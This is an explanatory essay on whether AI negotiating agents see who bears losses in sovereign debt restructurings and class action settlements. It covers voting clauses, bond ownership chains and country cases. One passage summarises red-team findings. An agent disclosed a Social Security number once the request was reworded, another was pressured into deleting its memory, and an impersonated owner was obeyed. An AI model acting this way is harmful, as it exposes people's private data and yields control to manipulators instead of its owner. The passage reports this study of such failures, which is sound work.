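# AI negotiators and dispersed stakeholders: do language models see who bears the losses?

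## What is the mistake, and which negotiators could make it?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to pursue a goal over several steps. People and firms have begun to let these agents negotiate for them. The agent makes offers, judges counteroffers, and accepts one or walks away. Suppose a government cannot repay its debts and sends an agent to bargain with "a fund" that holds $1 billion of its bonds. The two sides agree that the fund will lose 30 percent, and the $300 million comes out of the pensions of people who took no part in the talks.

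In debt restructurings and collective lawsuits, a few parties often negotiate on behalf of thousands of people. An agent that mistook those few for everyone affected would misjudge who loses from a deal, and by how much.

### Parties, constituencies and losses

The government in the example is the agent's principal, the person or body for whom an agent negotiates. The fund is the counterparty, the party at the table on the other side. It is also a representative because it speaks for others, as a committee of creditors does, or the lawyers for the claimants in a class action (class counsel). The people a representative speaks for are its constituency, here the pensioners. Diffuse stakeholders are many people who each have a small stake in a deal and do not negotiate it themselves. They can be on either side. On the agent's side, for example, the government speaks for its taxpayers, and an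 agent that works for class counsel has a representative as its principal.

A party's fallback is what it gets if the talks end without a deal. Negotiation courses call it the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that pits language models against each other and against business students, formally defines a party's fallback *b* as the value to that party of the best outcome available outside the talks. The party has reason to sign an agreement ω only if *u*(ω) ≥ *b*, where *u*(ω) is the agreement's value to that party.

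The condition covers only the people who sign. Suppose the fund would recover 60 cents on the dollar in court within three years, and the deal gives it 70 cents in new bonds that mature in twenty years. The fund may well prefer the deal. But if it has to cut pensions until the bonds mature, members who are already eighty could end up worse off than if the fund had gone to court. A deal that takes effect and leaves some group worse off than its fallback would have is a harmful exclusion.

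Loss incidence is how a loss is finally divided among people, regardless of which party bears it under the contract. Under the same contract with the government, the fund's $300 million loss could be divided in several ways. If the fund has 50,000 members and spreads the loss evenly, each loses $6,000. If its rules protect pensions already in payment, and half the members have retired, the other 25,000 lose $12,000 each. If an employer has promised the members fixed pensions and has the money to keep that promise, it may have to cover the loss, and the members would then lose nothing.

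### Three errors

An agent's stakeholder model is its understanding of who a deal affects, what they want and what they stand to lose. "Understanding" here doesn't imply an inner life. A group is part of the stakeholder model if the agent mentions it in its reasoning or answers, or if facts about the group change the agent's offers. The stakeholder model can be wrong in three ways.

- Omission leaves an affected group out. The agent compares what the government saves with what the fund gives up, and the pensioners never enter the comparison.
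- Merging treats a varied group as one party with one set of wishes. The agent notes that "the pensioners" want their money quickly, although members in their thirties would wait for more.
- Misplaced loss assigns a loss to the named party when others finally bear it, or the reverse. The agent books $300 million against the fund and nothing against its members, or books it against the members when their employer has to pay.

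These errors can occur separately. An agent may list the pensioners and still merge them, or may distinguish old members from young ones and still assume that the fund's reserves will absorb the loss. Each error also distorts a deal differently. An agent that omits the pensioners has no reason to look for terms that would spare them, even when such terms would cost its principal nothing. An agent that merges them chooses terms for an average member who may not exist. Misplacing the loss makes a large haircut (the share of a debt's value that creditors give up) look easier to bear than it is, since a fund with $100 billion can absorb a $300 million loss far more easily than most households can absorb a $12,000 one.

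A deal that hurts absent people does not prove that the agent made any of these errors. An agent could understand the pensioners' losses accurately and give them no weight. The fault would then be in how it weighs the losses, and telling it more about the pensioners would not change its offers. Another agent could understand the losses equally well and press for a deep haircut because its job is to get good terms for the government, its principal. A seller's agent does not owe the buyer's children a lower price, though the limits of that excuse are a matter for law and ethics. An observer who saw only the offers could not distinguish either agent from one that was unaware of the pensioners, because all three would ask for 30 percent.

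Treating many people as one party is also often harmless, and negotiation would hardly be possible without it. Someone buying steel from a company doesn't ask how the deal affects each shareholder. One condition that makes this shortcut safe is that the people have the same interests in the specific terms being negotiated. If all members of the fund lose the same share of their pension at the same time, and all can bear it about equally well, a deal that suits one suits the rest. But pensioners who all want a higher recovery may still disagree about how long to wait for it.

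The shortcut is also safe when people can instruct their representative, replace it, vote down what it brings back, or leave before the deal binds them. The representative's signature then reflects some consent from them, and the other side's agent can reasonably rely on it. How much consent it reflects depends on the rules. A vote protects members against a careless representative, but it does little for a minority whose interests the majority does not share. The shortcut is most dangerous when interests diverge and people hold these powers only in name.

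### How an agent comes by its picture

A language model takes in text and produces more text. To turn one into a negotiator, a developer writes software that assembles a new text at every turn, containing the instructions, the principal's private information, the messages so far and the latest offer. The model's output becomes the next move. In *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu 2026), the agent's instructions contain the task, a mandate, private facts about the principal, and documents it may share. The mandate sets one threshold above which the agent may accept an offer on its own and a lower limit it must never breach. For at most ten turns, the agent sends one message and takes one action per turn, such as proposing, accepting, rejecting, asking the principal or ending the talks. In similar exercises by Zhu and colleagues, each side gets private instructions, the two exchange messages for up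 to six rounds, and a program converts the final contract into a score for each side.

In both designs the text names the parties, and the agent starts from those names. If the instructions say "the Fund", the transcript shows messages from "the Fund" and the offer sheet has a column for "the Fund", then every piece of text about losses concerns the Fund. The model's training data surely mentions many times that pension funds have pensioners, but nothing in the loop requires the model to use that fact. This is an inference from how developers build such agents, and a strong model may well consider the pensioners unprompted.

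There is some evidence that negotiators do better when they keep track of what the opponent believes and wants. Zhu and colleagues tested models with and without a "harness", one part of which does this tracking while another plans tactics. In a job negotiation where good trades increase the joint gain, pairs of business students scored 0.874 on a scale of that gain. Claude Opus 4.5, playing both sides, rose from 0.800 without the harness to 0.903 with it, and GPT-4.1 rose from 0.805 to 0.895. GPT-5 scored 0.960 without it and barely changed with it. Because the harness combines tracking with planning, the improvement can't be attributed to tracking alone. The game also has only two parties, so the only other party to track is the opponent.

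### The diagnosis of a missing stakeholder model

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally that current agents lack an explicit stakeholder model. Such a model is a coherent representation of whom an agent serves, whom it deals with, whom its actions might affect, and what it owes to each. Without one, they write, agents default to satisfying "whoever is speaking most urgently, recently, or coercively".

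The study put six agents to work in a live setting, four running on the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, a machine of its own, a memory that lasted between sessions, and access to the chat service Discord; the agents also had email accounts. For two weeks twenty researchers dealt with them and tried to make them fail. The diagnosis draws on four of the resulting case studies:

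- Agents listed, created and searched through files for people who had no connection with the owner, as long as the request did not look openly harmful.
- An agent refused to give out a Social Security number when someone asked for it directly, then disclosed the number when the same person asked for the whole email thread.
- An agent called Ash had published researchers' names without their consent. One researcher used this to extract ever larger amends, rejecting each as insufficient, until Ash had agreed to delete its memory and leave the server.
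- A person posing as an agent's owner in another channel exploited the agent's inability to verify who was speaking.

These failures involved authority, disclosure and pressure. No one bargained over a loss or represented a constituency. The method is to search for single counterexamples, so the results show that the failures can happen, but not how often. Some attempts failed. For example, Jarvis, the agent that had handed over the emails, refused to change a bank account number in them despite repeated persuasion.

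The inference from conduct to diagnosis is also open to challenge. Shapira and colleagues suggest that Ash gave way because its training rewards helpfulness and a quick response to distress. An agent trained this way might have an accurate record of who its owner is and still yield to the person complaining. A model might also be able to work out who is affected, if asked, without an explicit component for doing so. The tendency to favour whoever is speaking matters most for absent stakeholders. Pensioners send no messages in a bond negotiation, so little would prompt an agent with this tendency to favour them.

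### How well the agents bargain

The agents are already good at the skills that negotiation courses teach. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, against students finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school. Across 68 balanced sessions of bargaining over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the surplus (the value a deal creates beyond both sides' fallbacks). GPT-5 was always the buyer, so its role may explain some of the gap. The students had just received special coaching for a job negotiation over seven issues, and they took 53.8 percent across 40 sessions, a lead too small to be statistically significant.

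Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain with each other over a supply contract. Only the buyer knew the likely demand for the goods, and the two sides had to agree on a quantity and a payment. The agents reached agreement in 98.9 percent of 9,840 negotiations. But the weakest class of models accepted a contract that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle class and zero for the strongest.

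The design does not support inferring from that steep fall that stronger models will also stop overlooking pensioners. Liang and Xu put the payoff formulas in the instructions, and they say that they were auditing how well agents execute a strategy, so the agents did not need to discover the setting for themselves. A strong model avoided a loss that it could calculate, because the instructions named the affected party and gave its payoff formula. A model would not be given the name of a pensioner behind a fund or a formula for that pensioner's payoff.

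Negotiating skillfully is also different from faithfully serving the principal, the person the agent represents. Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on negotiations over refunds, bills, rents and private sales. Depending on the model, they reached the right outcome without breaking the principal's limits or confidences in 6 to 75 percent of episodes. A simple rule-based program did so in 92 percent. Liu did not test the leading commercial models, which may do better.

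The AI company Anthropic ran two experiments with real people and real goods. In one, *Project Deal* (2026), the company's model Claude briefly interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded for a week in December 2025 without human intervention. In the version of the market that counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel versions, Anthropic gave some participants a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer both times.

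The participants did not notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results from Haiku. The participants were volunteers from one company whose agents traded household goods, but they had seen the terms of every deal made for them. Pensioners learn of a restructuring late, if at all, and through a fund's accounts, so they would presumably find it even harder to tell that an agent had served them badly.

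The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), measured how well an agent could predict the preferences of the person it acts for. Employees in six offices brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for about five minutes about their reading. Each then ranked ten books, and the company compared the ranking with one the agent had made for them. The two agreed on 61 percent of pairs, compared with half for a random order. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It also concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the participants. An agent in a debt negotiation would not have talked with the other side's pensioners, so its assumptions about their wishes would come from the documents or from general knowledge.

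### Where they are in use

Commercial use has begun with small and frequent transactions. Liang and Xu report that Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate with thousands of suppliers over "tail-spend" contracts, the many minor purchases that nobody has time to negotiate one by one. They add that Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit manage procurement negotiations for Boeing, BP and other large buyers, and that Alibaba offers sourcing agents that bargain with suppliers over price. For the procurement firms, they mostly cite the vendors' own websites, which are good evidence that the products exist but weaker evidence of how much the agents decide alone.

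Dealings among many independent agents are at an earlier stage. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes such systems as "still in their infancy". Agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must treat one another as lasting peers with their own goals. If agents understand a visible counterpart this unreliably, there is little reason to assume they understand the people behind it any better.

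None of these uses is a sovereign restructuring or a class settlement. The commercial examples are purchasing and online trade, and the experiments used simulated contracts, household goods and books. Despite its name, Liu's SovereignNegotiation-Bench contains no government debt. A finance ministry or a law firm could use an agent to prepare its offers without announcing it, so a lack of public examples would be weak evidence against private use. The claim that agents would misjudge who bears the losses in large deals, where each signatory represents thousands of people, is an inference from smaller deals.

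## Who bears the loss when a government restructures its debt?

A government restructures its debt when its creditors agree to take less money, to wait longer for it, or both. No court can list a government's creditors and impose a settlement on them, as a court can when a company goes bankrupt, so the government has to reach an agreement with each kind of creditor: other governments, banks, and the investors who hold its bonds. A bond is a tradable promise to pay interest (the coupon) and to repay a sum (the principal) on a set date.

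The restructuring procedure largely determines whom a negotiator meets. An agent working for a finance ministry would deal with a few committees and their advisers, but with almost none of the people who ultimately bear the loss.

### From default to exchange

The Global Sovereign Debt Roundtable is a forum led by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the G20 presidency. Its manual for finance ministries, *Sovereign Debt Restructuring* (2026), draws on recent cases, especially those under the Common Framework, the G20's procedure for poorer countries. A typical case runs roughly as follows:

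1. The government stops paying. It misses a payment or announces a standstill on some of its debts, and it hires lawyers and financial advisers.
2. IMF staff analyse the debt. They forecast the economy and calculate how much relief the country needs, an amount known as the restructuring envelope.
3. The government decides which debts to include. It generally leaves out short-term debt. Debt to its own residents is a harder choice, because cutting it can damage local banks and growth.
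4. Governments that have lent to the country form an official creditor committee. They assure the IMF that they will grant enough relief, the IMF's board approves a loan, and the committee then agrees on its main terms.
5. Large bondholders form a committee of their own, called "ad hoc" because it exists only for this case. The government negotiates financial terms with it and announces an agreement in principle.
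6. The government offers all bondholders new bonds for their old ones and asks them to vote.
7. If enough of them agree, it exchanges every bond, including those of holders who refused or never answered.

In the fastest recent case under the Common Framework, the IMF's board gave its approval two to three months after the country reached a preliminary deal with IMF staff, and official creditors agreed on terms six months after that. Zambia took far longer, applying in February 2021 and completing its bond exchange in June 2024, according to Wilton Park (2024), a British forum for policy discussions. In November 2023, official creditors stopped a deal with Zambia's bondholders, even though the IMF had found it consistent with its debt targets and the bondholders had already amended it.

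Official creditors have this power because they insist on comparability of treatment, the principle that private creditors must give up about as much as they do. Under the Common Framework, they compare the change in payments during the IMF programme, the change in how long creditors wait on average to be paid, and the fall in the debt's present value at a discount rate of 5 percent. Present value is what a future payment is worth today. At 5 percent, $100 due in ten years is worth 100/1.05¹⁰, or about $61. Postponing a $100 payment by ten years without interest therefore costs the creditor about 39 percent of its value, although the sum owed stays the same.

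None of these measures depends on who ultimately bears a creditor's losses. A bond held by a pension scheme counts the same as an identical bond held by a hedge fund, so an agent could calculate comparability perfectly without learning anything about who bears the loss.

### From the register to the owner

The register of an international bond usually lists only a nominee company, which holds the whole issue for a clearing system such as Euroclear. Custodian banks, which keep securities for clients, have accounts at the clearing system. A custodian's client may be an investment fund, and one of the fund's investors may be a pension scheme. Five intermediaries separate a teacher in that scheme from the government: the scheme, the fund, the custodian, the clearing system and the nominee.

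Offers pass down this chain, and votes return the same way. The fund's manager normally decides how to vote, so the offer never reaches the teacher. Someone who bought the bond through a local bank has a shorter chain and can cast their own vote, if the bank passes on the notice in time and the customer understands it.

Outsiders can trace only part of the chain of ownership. FRAPP, a Senegalese activist movement, and Debt Justice, a British campaign group, tried to find out who owned Senegal's international bonds. In *Profiting from debt* (2026), they identified the owners of $1.7 billion, or 34 percent of the total. Most were asset managers that disclose their holdings to regulators. The largest was Capital Group with $193 million, followed by BlackRock with $142 million. Even these firms manage the bonds for clients, who bear the gains and losses.

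An agent with access to the same public data could hardly do better. It can't be blamed for failing to name the final owners of the other 66 percent, but it would commit the error of omission if it treated them as if they didn't exist.

### How a vote binds people who never voted

Each bondholder has a reason to refuse a deal, because if the others accept less, the government can afford to pay that bondholder in full. *How to Restructure Sovereign Debt* (2019) calls this the creditor coordination problem, or the holdout problem. Collective action clauses, which are written into the bond, address it by letting a large majority of bondholders make a deal binding on the rest.

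The International Capital Market Association (ICMA), a trade body, wrote the model clauses used in many of today's bonds. When ICMA (2014) published a revised version, its general counsel referred to the fallout from Argentina's default. ICMA's *Standard Aggregated Collective Action Clauses* (2015) provide three ways to change the amount, date or currency of a payment. In these clauses, a "series" is one bond issue.

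| Type of vote | Share of outstanding principal that must agree | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| One series | At least 75% of that series | None on equal terms across series |
| Several series, counted together | At least 75% of all affected series combined | All holders get the same offer or the same menu of options |
| Several series, counted twice | At least 66⅔% of all affected series combined, and more than 50% of each one | Offers may differ between series |

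Bondholders' votes are weighted by the amount they hold, so a fund with $50 million in bonds has a thousand times the weight of a retired couple with $50,000. Bonds that the government controls don't count. The result binds all holders, whether or not they voted.

Suppose twelve funds hold $760 million of a $1,000 million bond, and some 9,000 small holders have the other $240 million, about $26,700 each. With 76 percent of the bond, the funds can pass a restructuring deal alone. Even if all the small holders organised and voted against it, they would have only 24 percent, and blocking it takes more than 25. An agent that reads "holders of 76 percent accepted" has an accurate account of the vote, but it would be wrong to conclude that three-quarters of the holders agreed, since the twelve funds are only about 0.1 percent of them.

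Small bondholders receive the same terms per dollar as the funds, but the terms may suit them less. A fund can wait fifteen years for a new bond to mature, or sell it immediately, with professionals to judge the price. A retiree who relies on the interest may be unable to wait and may sell at a poor price.

A slight change in the numbers gives the small holders much more influence. If the funds held $740 million, they would need votes from small holders with another $10 million of the debt. Because the clauses require a share of all outstanding principal, a holder who does nothing has the same effect as one who votes no. The government would have a reason to find the small holders, explain the offer and perhaps pay them to respond.

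Counting several series together can remove that reason. Suppose institutions hold all of a $3,000 million series and households hold all of a $1,000 million series. If every institution accepts a uniform offer, the vote reaches exactly the 75 percent required, and the deal binds the households even if none of them wants it. A vote with two counts would also require more than $500 million from the households' own series. An agent advising on which vote to use would be helping to decide, perhaps without accounting for it, whether the households could block the deal.

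### When the creditor at the table has gained

The investor who holds a bond at the time of the exchange is often not the one who bears the loss, because bonds change hands.

Suppose a saver buys a bond at its issue price of 100. The government gets into trouble, and the saver sells to a fund at 35. In the restructuring the fund receives new bonds worth 60. The announcement says that creditors took a loss of 40 percent, yet the fund has gained 25, or 71 percent of what it paid. The saver has lost 65. Leaving interest aside, the two results add up to the loss on the bond:

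(35 − 100) + (60 − 35) = 60 − 100 = −40

Trading the debt changes who bears the loss but not the total loss, however many trades there are, because each sale price is also the next owner's purchase price and cancels out.

The Atlantic Council's *Inside the power struggle over Venezuela's debt restructuring* discusses investors who bought Venezuelan bonds at 5 cents on the dollar. If the bonds ended up at about 45 cents, the midpoint of current estimates, these investors would have about nine times their money. Anyone who had paid close to face value would lose more than half of their money under the same deal.

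FRAPP and Debt Justice made a similar calculation for Senegal. They compared the profit on its bonds, if Senegal paid them in full, with the profit on lending the same sum to the US government. The profit on the bonds was 42 percent higher for investors who had bought at issue, 67 percent higher at the average price since 2020, and 92 to 100 percent higher at the prices of March 2026. FRAPP and Debt Justice could not establish how many holders belonged to each group, so their central estimate of $2.2 billion in total profit depends on a guess that half had bought at issue. They were also campaigning for debt relief, and Senegal no longer proposes to pay in full.

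An agent can therefore be wrong in either direction about who bears the loss. It might associate funds with pensioners and assume that the pensioners behind this one have lost 40 percent. Or it might associate funds with "vulture funds", which buy distressed debt cheaply, and assume that this fund did the same, although it bought at issue for a pension scheme. A fund that bought at 35 may also manage pension money, in which case its pensioners have gained at the expense of other savers.

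The price the fund paid also has little effect on what it will accept. Its claim in court is normally the same whether it paid 35 or 100, so its fallback is the same too. Better terms can't help the saver who sold, because any extra money goes to the current owner. The purchase price matters for judging who lost, but an agent that used it to predict the fund's lowest acceptable offer could easily miscalculate.

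### Argentina, Sri Lanka and Ghana

In three restructurings that hit households directly, different people sat at the table, and the losers found different ways to be heard.

Argentina stopped paying roughly $80 billion of bonds at the end of 2001. About 450,000 Italians held some of them, mostly because their banks had sold them the bonds as an ordinary investment. A global committee of bondholders, in which the Italians' association was prominent, tried to negotiate. Argentina instead made a take-it-or-leave-it offer in early 2005. By the government's count, holders of about 76 percent of the debt accepted. Most economists' estimates put the loss at around three-quarters of the bonds' value.

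The old bonds generally had no clause that could bind holders who refused the 2005 offer, so many Italians kept their claims. In 2006 their association, Task Force Argentina, helped about 180,000 of them bring a case at the World Bank's arbitration centre. About 60,000 remained in the case after Argentina improved its offer in 2010, and in 2011 the tribunal agreed to hear their claims together. Argentina settled in 2016 for $1.35 billion, about 150 percent of the original principal. Holders who accepted in 2005, often because they needed money or had given up, did much worse than those who could wait until 2016.

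The association representing the Italian savers had interests of its own. Italian banks had founded it, and some of their customers were suing them for selling the bonds. A claim against Argentina directed anger away from the banks. An agent that assumed the association spoke for Italian savers would have been largely right about the claim but might have missed this conflict of interest.

In Sri Lanka's 2023 debt restructuring, the state was the borrower and also managed one of the lenders. That lender was the Employees' Provident Fund, a compulsory retirement fund for private-sector workers, which the central bank manages. The government offered to exchange retirement funds' bonds for longer-dated ones that would pay 12 percent interest at first and 9 percent later. A fund that refused would pay 30 percent tax on its bond income instead of 14 percent. The government left banks out of this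 exchange to protect the financial system. The workers had no separate representative in the negotiations. Trade unions protested, but parliament approved the plan within days, and the Provident Fund took part.

The workers lost interest that they would have earned over the following years. Inflation, which peaked at around 70 percent in 2022, had already cut the value of their savings. No member's balance fell, so an agent that looked only for a reduction in principal would have found no loss. ICMA's rule against counting government-controlled bonds addresses this kind of conflict of interest, but it applies to votes on bonds whose terms include the rule, and Sri Lanka did not use such a vote here.

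In December 2022, Ghana announced an exchange of its domestic debt that included pension funds but not individual bondholders. After unions threatened to strike, the government exempted the pension funds and brought in individuals before the end of the month. The individual holders, who had no union, formed associations, and in February 2023 pensioners with savings in bonds picketed the finance ministry, joined by a retired chief justice. The finance minister then agreed to exempt the pensioners. Holders of about 85 percent of the eligible bonds took part in the exchange, and banks bore much of the loss. The pension funds accepted a separate exchange with better terms later that year.

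In Ghana, each exemption left a smaller group to provide the debt relief. The order in which groups won exemptions depended on how quickly they could organise and how much disruption they could cause, which has little to do with how well they could absorb a loss. Their objections also came after the government had published its terms, so an agent that prepared the first offer from the list of eligible holders would not have heard from pensioners until they protested outside the ministry.

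### Ethiopia, Senegal and Venezuela in 2026

Ethiopia is close to the last step of its debt restructuring. Its only international bond, worth $1 billion, has been in default since December 2023. A preliminary deal with bondholders in January 2026 failed when official creditors found it too generous, and talks collapsed again in May. Ethiopia's Ministry of Finance announced new terms on June 29 in *Ethiopia reaches agreement in principle with Ad Hoc Committee of bondholders* (2026). The official creditors accepted them in a letter dated July 31, which the ministry published in *Ethiopia announces favourable comparability of treatment assessment of Official Creditor Committee* (2026).

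The formal offer followed on November 25. As allAfrica's *Ethiopia Targets Dec. 18 Settlement to End Nearly Three-Year Eurobond Default* (2026) describes it, the holder of $1,000 in old bonds would get:

- $880 in new bonds that pay 6.15 percent and mature in 2029;
- about $89.77 in cash for three missed coupons;
- a $5 fee for responding by December 11;
- a warrant, which is a right to buy a future Ethiopian bond on terms fixed now, and which Ethiopia may instead buy back for at most $90.

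Holders of 75 percent of the bond can make the exchange binding on all. The haircut is 12 percent of principal, but the other items make up for much or all of it. The old bond traded at around 110 cents on the dollar after the January deal, according to 2merkato's *Ethiopia's Eurobond Gains After Government Reports Tentative Restructuring Terms*, a price that included the prospect of receiving unpaid interest. Someone who sold at a low price during the default may have lost more than anyone who takes part in the exchange.

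The warrant is worth more to a large investor than to a small one. A fund can calculate its value, hold it until 2028 and then buy the new bond or sell the right to do so. A small holder may not know what a warrant is. Holders who do not respond must also certify later that they are eligible before they can receive the new securities.

Senegal is at a much earlier stage. Its debt crisis began in 2024, when a new government revealed that its predecessor had misreported borrowing. Rating agencies put the misreported amount at about $13 billion. In September 2026 the country asked for relief under the Common Framework. Reuters reported in a story carried by Channel Africa, *Senegal's bilateral lenders form official creditor committee*, that the country's official creditors formed a committee in late November with China and France as co-chairs. Senegal's bond due in 2048 was trading at about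 48.5 cents on the dollar.

Senegal has already decided to spare holders of its debt in CFA francs, the regional currency. Its finance ministry explains in *Senegal takes a decisive step in its active debt management strategy* that it excluded all of this debt because the regional market is so important to the state and the economy. This protects local banks and their savers from a direct cut. If the total relief that Senegal needs stays the same, holders of foreign-currency debt, some of whom are savers too, will bear a larger share of the losses.

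Bondholders with different interests are organising. Hedge funds including Farallon and VR Capital began to coordinate in early September, according to Africa Intelligence's *Dakar's debt talks spur hedge fund consultations* (2026). Days later, White & Case's *Formation of Ad Hoc Senegal Bondholder Group* (2026) introduced a group of "the largest, long-term institutional holders". In October, bondholders with $2.2 billion warned the government, according to The Rio Times' *Senegal Bondholders With US$2.2bn Warn Dakar* (2026). A fund that recently bought bonds at 48 cents could react very differently to an offer of 60 cents than an insurer that has held them since they were issued. An agent that grouped both together as "the bondholders" would not account for this difference.

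Venezuela plans the largest debt restructuring in history, according to Euronews' *Venezuela plans biggest debt restructuring ever* (2026). The government and the state oil company PDVSA owe about $60 billion on international bonds, before unpaid interest, according to estimates cited in the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Venezuela's Debt Restructuring*. The rest of the debt includes court and arbitration awards, suppliers' claims, oil debts and loans from China, Russia and Iran. Many of the government's bonds have older voting terms that let the holders of one series block a deal for that series. These terms could give small holders more power than ICMA's newer clauses would, but they could do the same for a hedge fund that buys enough of a single series.

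The main bondholder committee had grown to $22 billion by October, about 40 percent of all outstanding debt, according to a Bloomberg story republished by Confirmado (2026). That percentage fits the bonds better than the whole debt. The committee's members include Fidelity, T. Rowe Price and Morgan Stanley, according to the Atlantic Council. The Venezuela Creditor Committee (2026) calls itself "a representative and diverse group" of investors in its press release. Its members may well be diverse as investors, but they are firms, and the description does not cover how many people's money they manage or what those people would prefer.

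### What committees are good for

A government cannot negotiate with 9,000 people one by one, and delay can hurt all of them. Lenders without a committee have faced worse delays. In its *6th GSDR Cochairs Progress Report* (2026), the Global Sovereign Debt Roundtable attributes recent delays in restructuring bank loans to the lack of any mechanism to coordinate the banks.

A debt restructuring can move quickly when a committee represents creditors. In June 2026, holders of defaulted notes backed by Ghana's government were invited to exchange them. Cleary Gottlieb's *Ad Hoc Committee in Ghana Debt Restructuring* (2026) reports that the committee represented more than 66 percent of the notes, that every holder took part, and that settlement was due 17 days after the launch. The law firm represented the committee and was advertising its success. The 17 days also exclude the earlier negotiations.

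Small holders also benefit from a committee. It hires lawyers and bankers whom no household could afford, and its members own the same bond, so any better price they win goes to every holder. When several series vote together, ICMA's clauses require the same payment per dollar of principal for all of them. The committee and a small holder who still has the bond have similar interests in the size of the haircut.

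Committee members and other bondholders differ more on costs. Ethiopia agreed to pay its committee a "work fee" of $10 million, and to deduct the cost of the committee's advisers proportionally from what all holders receive. The missed coupons come to $99.38 per $1,000, and holders are to get $89.77 after the deduction, so each pays about $9.61 per $1,000. The committee controls about 45 percent of the bond, so if its members divided the work fee in proportion to their holdings, they would each receive about $22 per $1,000. One can defend the fee as pay for months of work that benefited other holders, but it still means that the members signed a better deal for themselves than for the holders who had to accept it later.

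Small holders would struggle to set up a rival committee. ICMA's optional provisions on committees let holders of at least 25 percent of the affected bonds appoint one, and the government must deal with it in good faith and pay its reasonable costs. The 9,000 people in the example above hold 24 percent, which is enough to demand a meeting (the threshold is 10 percent) but not to appoint a committee. Even if they held 25 percent, the government would not have to talk to the two committees separately.

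An ICMA committee represents the holders who appointed it and any others who wish it to, but it cannot vote on anyone's behalf. When a committee accepts an offer, an agent on the government's side learns that some large, professional holders find the price acceptable. The agent learns much less about a retired holder who cannot wait until 2029, and nothing about the people on the government's side who will have to fund the payments.

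But abolishing committees would not give these people a voice. Argentina refused to negotiate with a committee in 2005, and the Italian households had to either accept a loss of about three-quarters or spend years in litigation.

### The share that the population pays

The largest group of diffuse stakeholders is the debtor country's population, which bears losses through higher taxes and reduced services. The finance ministry represents these people, so when an AI agent negotiates for the ministry, they are its principal's constituents. They benefit from a deeper haircut, which leaves more money for clinics and schools, but a longer dispute hurts them by keeping investment away and delaying recovery.

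How much of the burden they carry is disputed. McNair (2026) argues in *The Debt Toll Booth* that debt relief reaches them. Thirty-seven countries received more than $100 billion of relief under two programmes that began around the turn of the century. Afterwards, these countries spent about five times as much on health, education and other social services as on debt payments, and child and maternal mortality fell. But this ratio rises when debt payments fall, even if social spending stays the same. A country that spends 100 on each reaches a ratio of five when its debt payments drop to 20. The fall in mortality is more persuasive, though aid, economic growth and better medicine may also have contributed.

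The population often begins to bear losses before any creditor does. Senegal's finance ministry reports that the government cut the budget deficit from 13.4 percent of national income in 2024 to 6.4 percent in 2025, well before it asked for debt relief. The government also has unpaid bills to private firms, whose owners and workers are in effect lending it money without having agreed to.

The African debt network AFRODAD expects Senegal's IMF programme to bring further austerity. In *Debt Restructuring*, it asks the IMF to consider suspending such measures and calls for a pause in debt payments while the country waits. The Global Sovereign Debt Roundtable instead stresses that putting an IMF programme in place quickly helps to stabilise the economy. Both could be right about different people, since a programme that steadies the currency may help people with savings while a cut in subsidies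 hurts people who have no savings.

In a domestic restructuring, the same people can lose as savers and gain as taxpayers. When Sri Lanka lowered the interest on the Provident Fund's bonds, it reduced what taxpayers owed by the amount that workers gave up. Many workers also pay taxes, so they recovered part of their loss as taxpayers. A worker with large retirement savings and a low tax bill lost overall, whereas a well-paid civil servant outside the fund may have gained. An AI negotiator that recorded a saving for "Sri Lanka" and a loss for "the Fund" would have missed this transfer between residents.

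## Who bears the loss when a class action settles?

A settlement in an American class action can bind millions of people who, unlike bondholders in a restructuring, don't get to vote on it. Some of them don't know there was a lawsuit.

A class action is a suit that a few people bring on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. If a bank overcharges ten million customers, two or three of them, called the named plaintiffs, can sue for all. The judge appoints lawyers for the class, known as class counsel, who run the case and negotiate with the bank. The other customers are absent members and don't have to do anything.

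### How a settlement binds people who never agreed to it

Under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can certify a class only if it has too many members to name them all in one suit and they share questions of law or fact. The named plaintiffs must have claims typical of the class and be able to protect the other members' interests. In most suits for money, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones, and a class action must be better than other ways of resolving the dispute. Members of such a class receive notice and stay in it unless they opt out, which preserves their right to sue on their own.

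If the lawyers reach a settlement, the judge holds a hearing, considers objections, and approves the deal only after finding it "fair, reasonable, and adequate". The judge asks whether the lawyers bargained at arm's length, whether the relief is adequate given the risks of a trial, and whether the deal treats class members equitably relative to one another. The judge can reject the settlement or press the lawyers for changes, but cannot rewrite it.

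Absent class members have agreed to neither the terms of a settlement nor the choice of the lawyers who negotiated it, as Erichson and Leib (2023) point out in *Class Action Settlements as Contracts?*. Courts nevertheless often call these settlements contracts. A lawyer in an ordinary lawsuit can settle because the client has given permission, but in a class action the authority comes from the court, whose judgment prevents members from suing again over the same claims, just as it would if they had lost at trial.

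Plaintiffs' lawyers often negotiate a settlement before a judge has certified the class. A single ruling then appoints them to represent the class and approves their deal. Without a deal, they may never represent the class or earn a fee, so the defendant has some influence over who represents the people suing it. An AI agent negotiating for the defendant can therefore infer very little about class members' wishes from their lawyers' signature.

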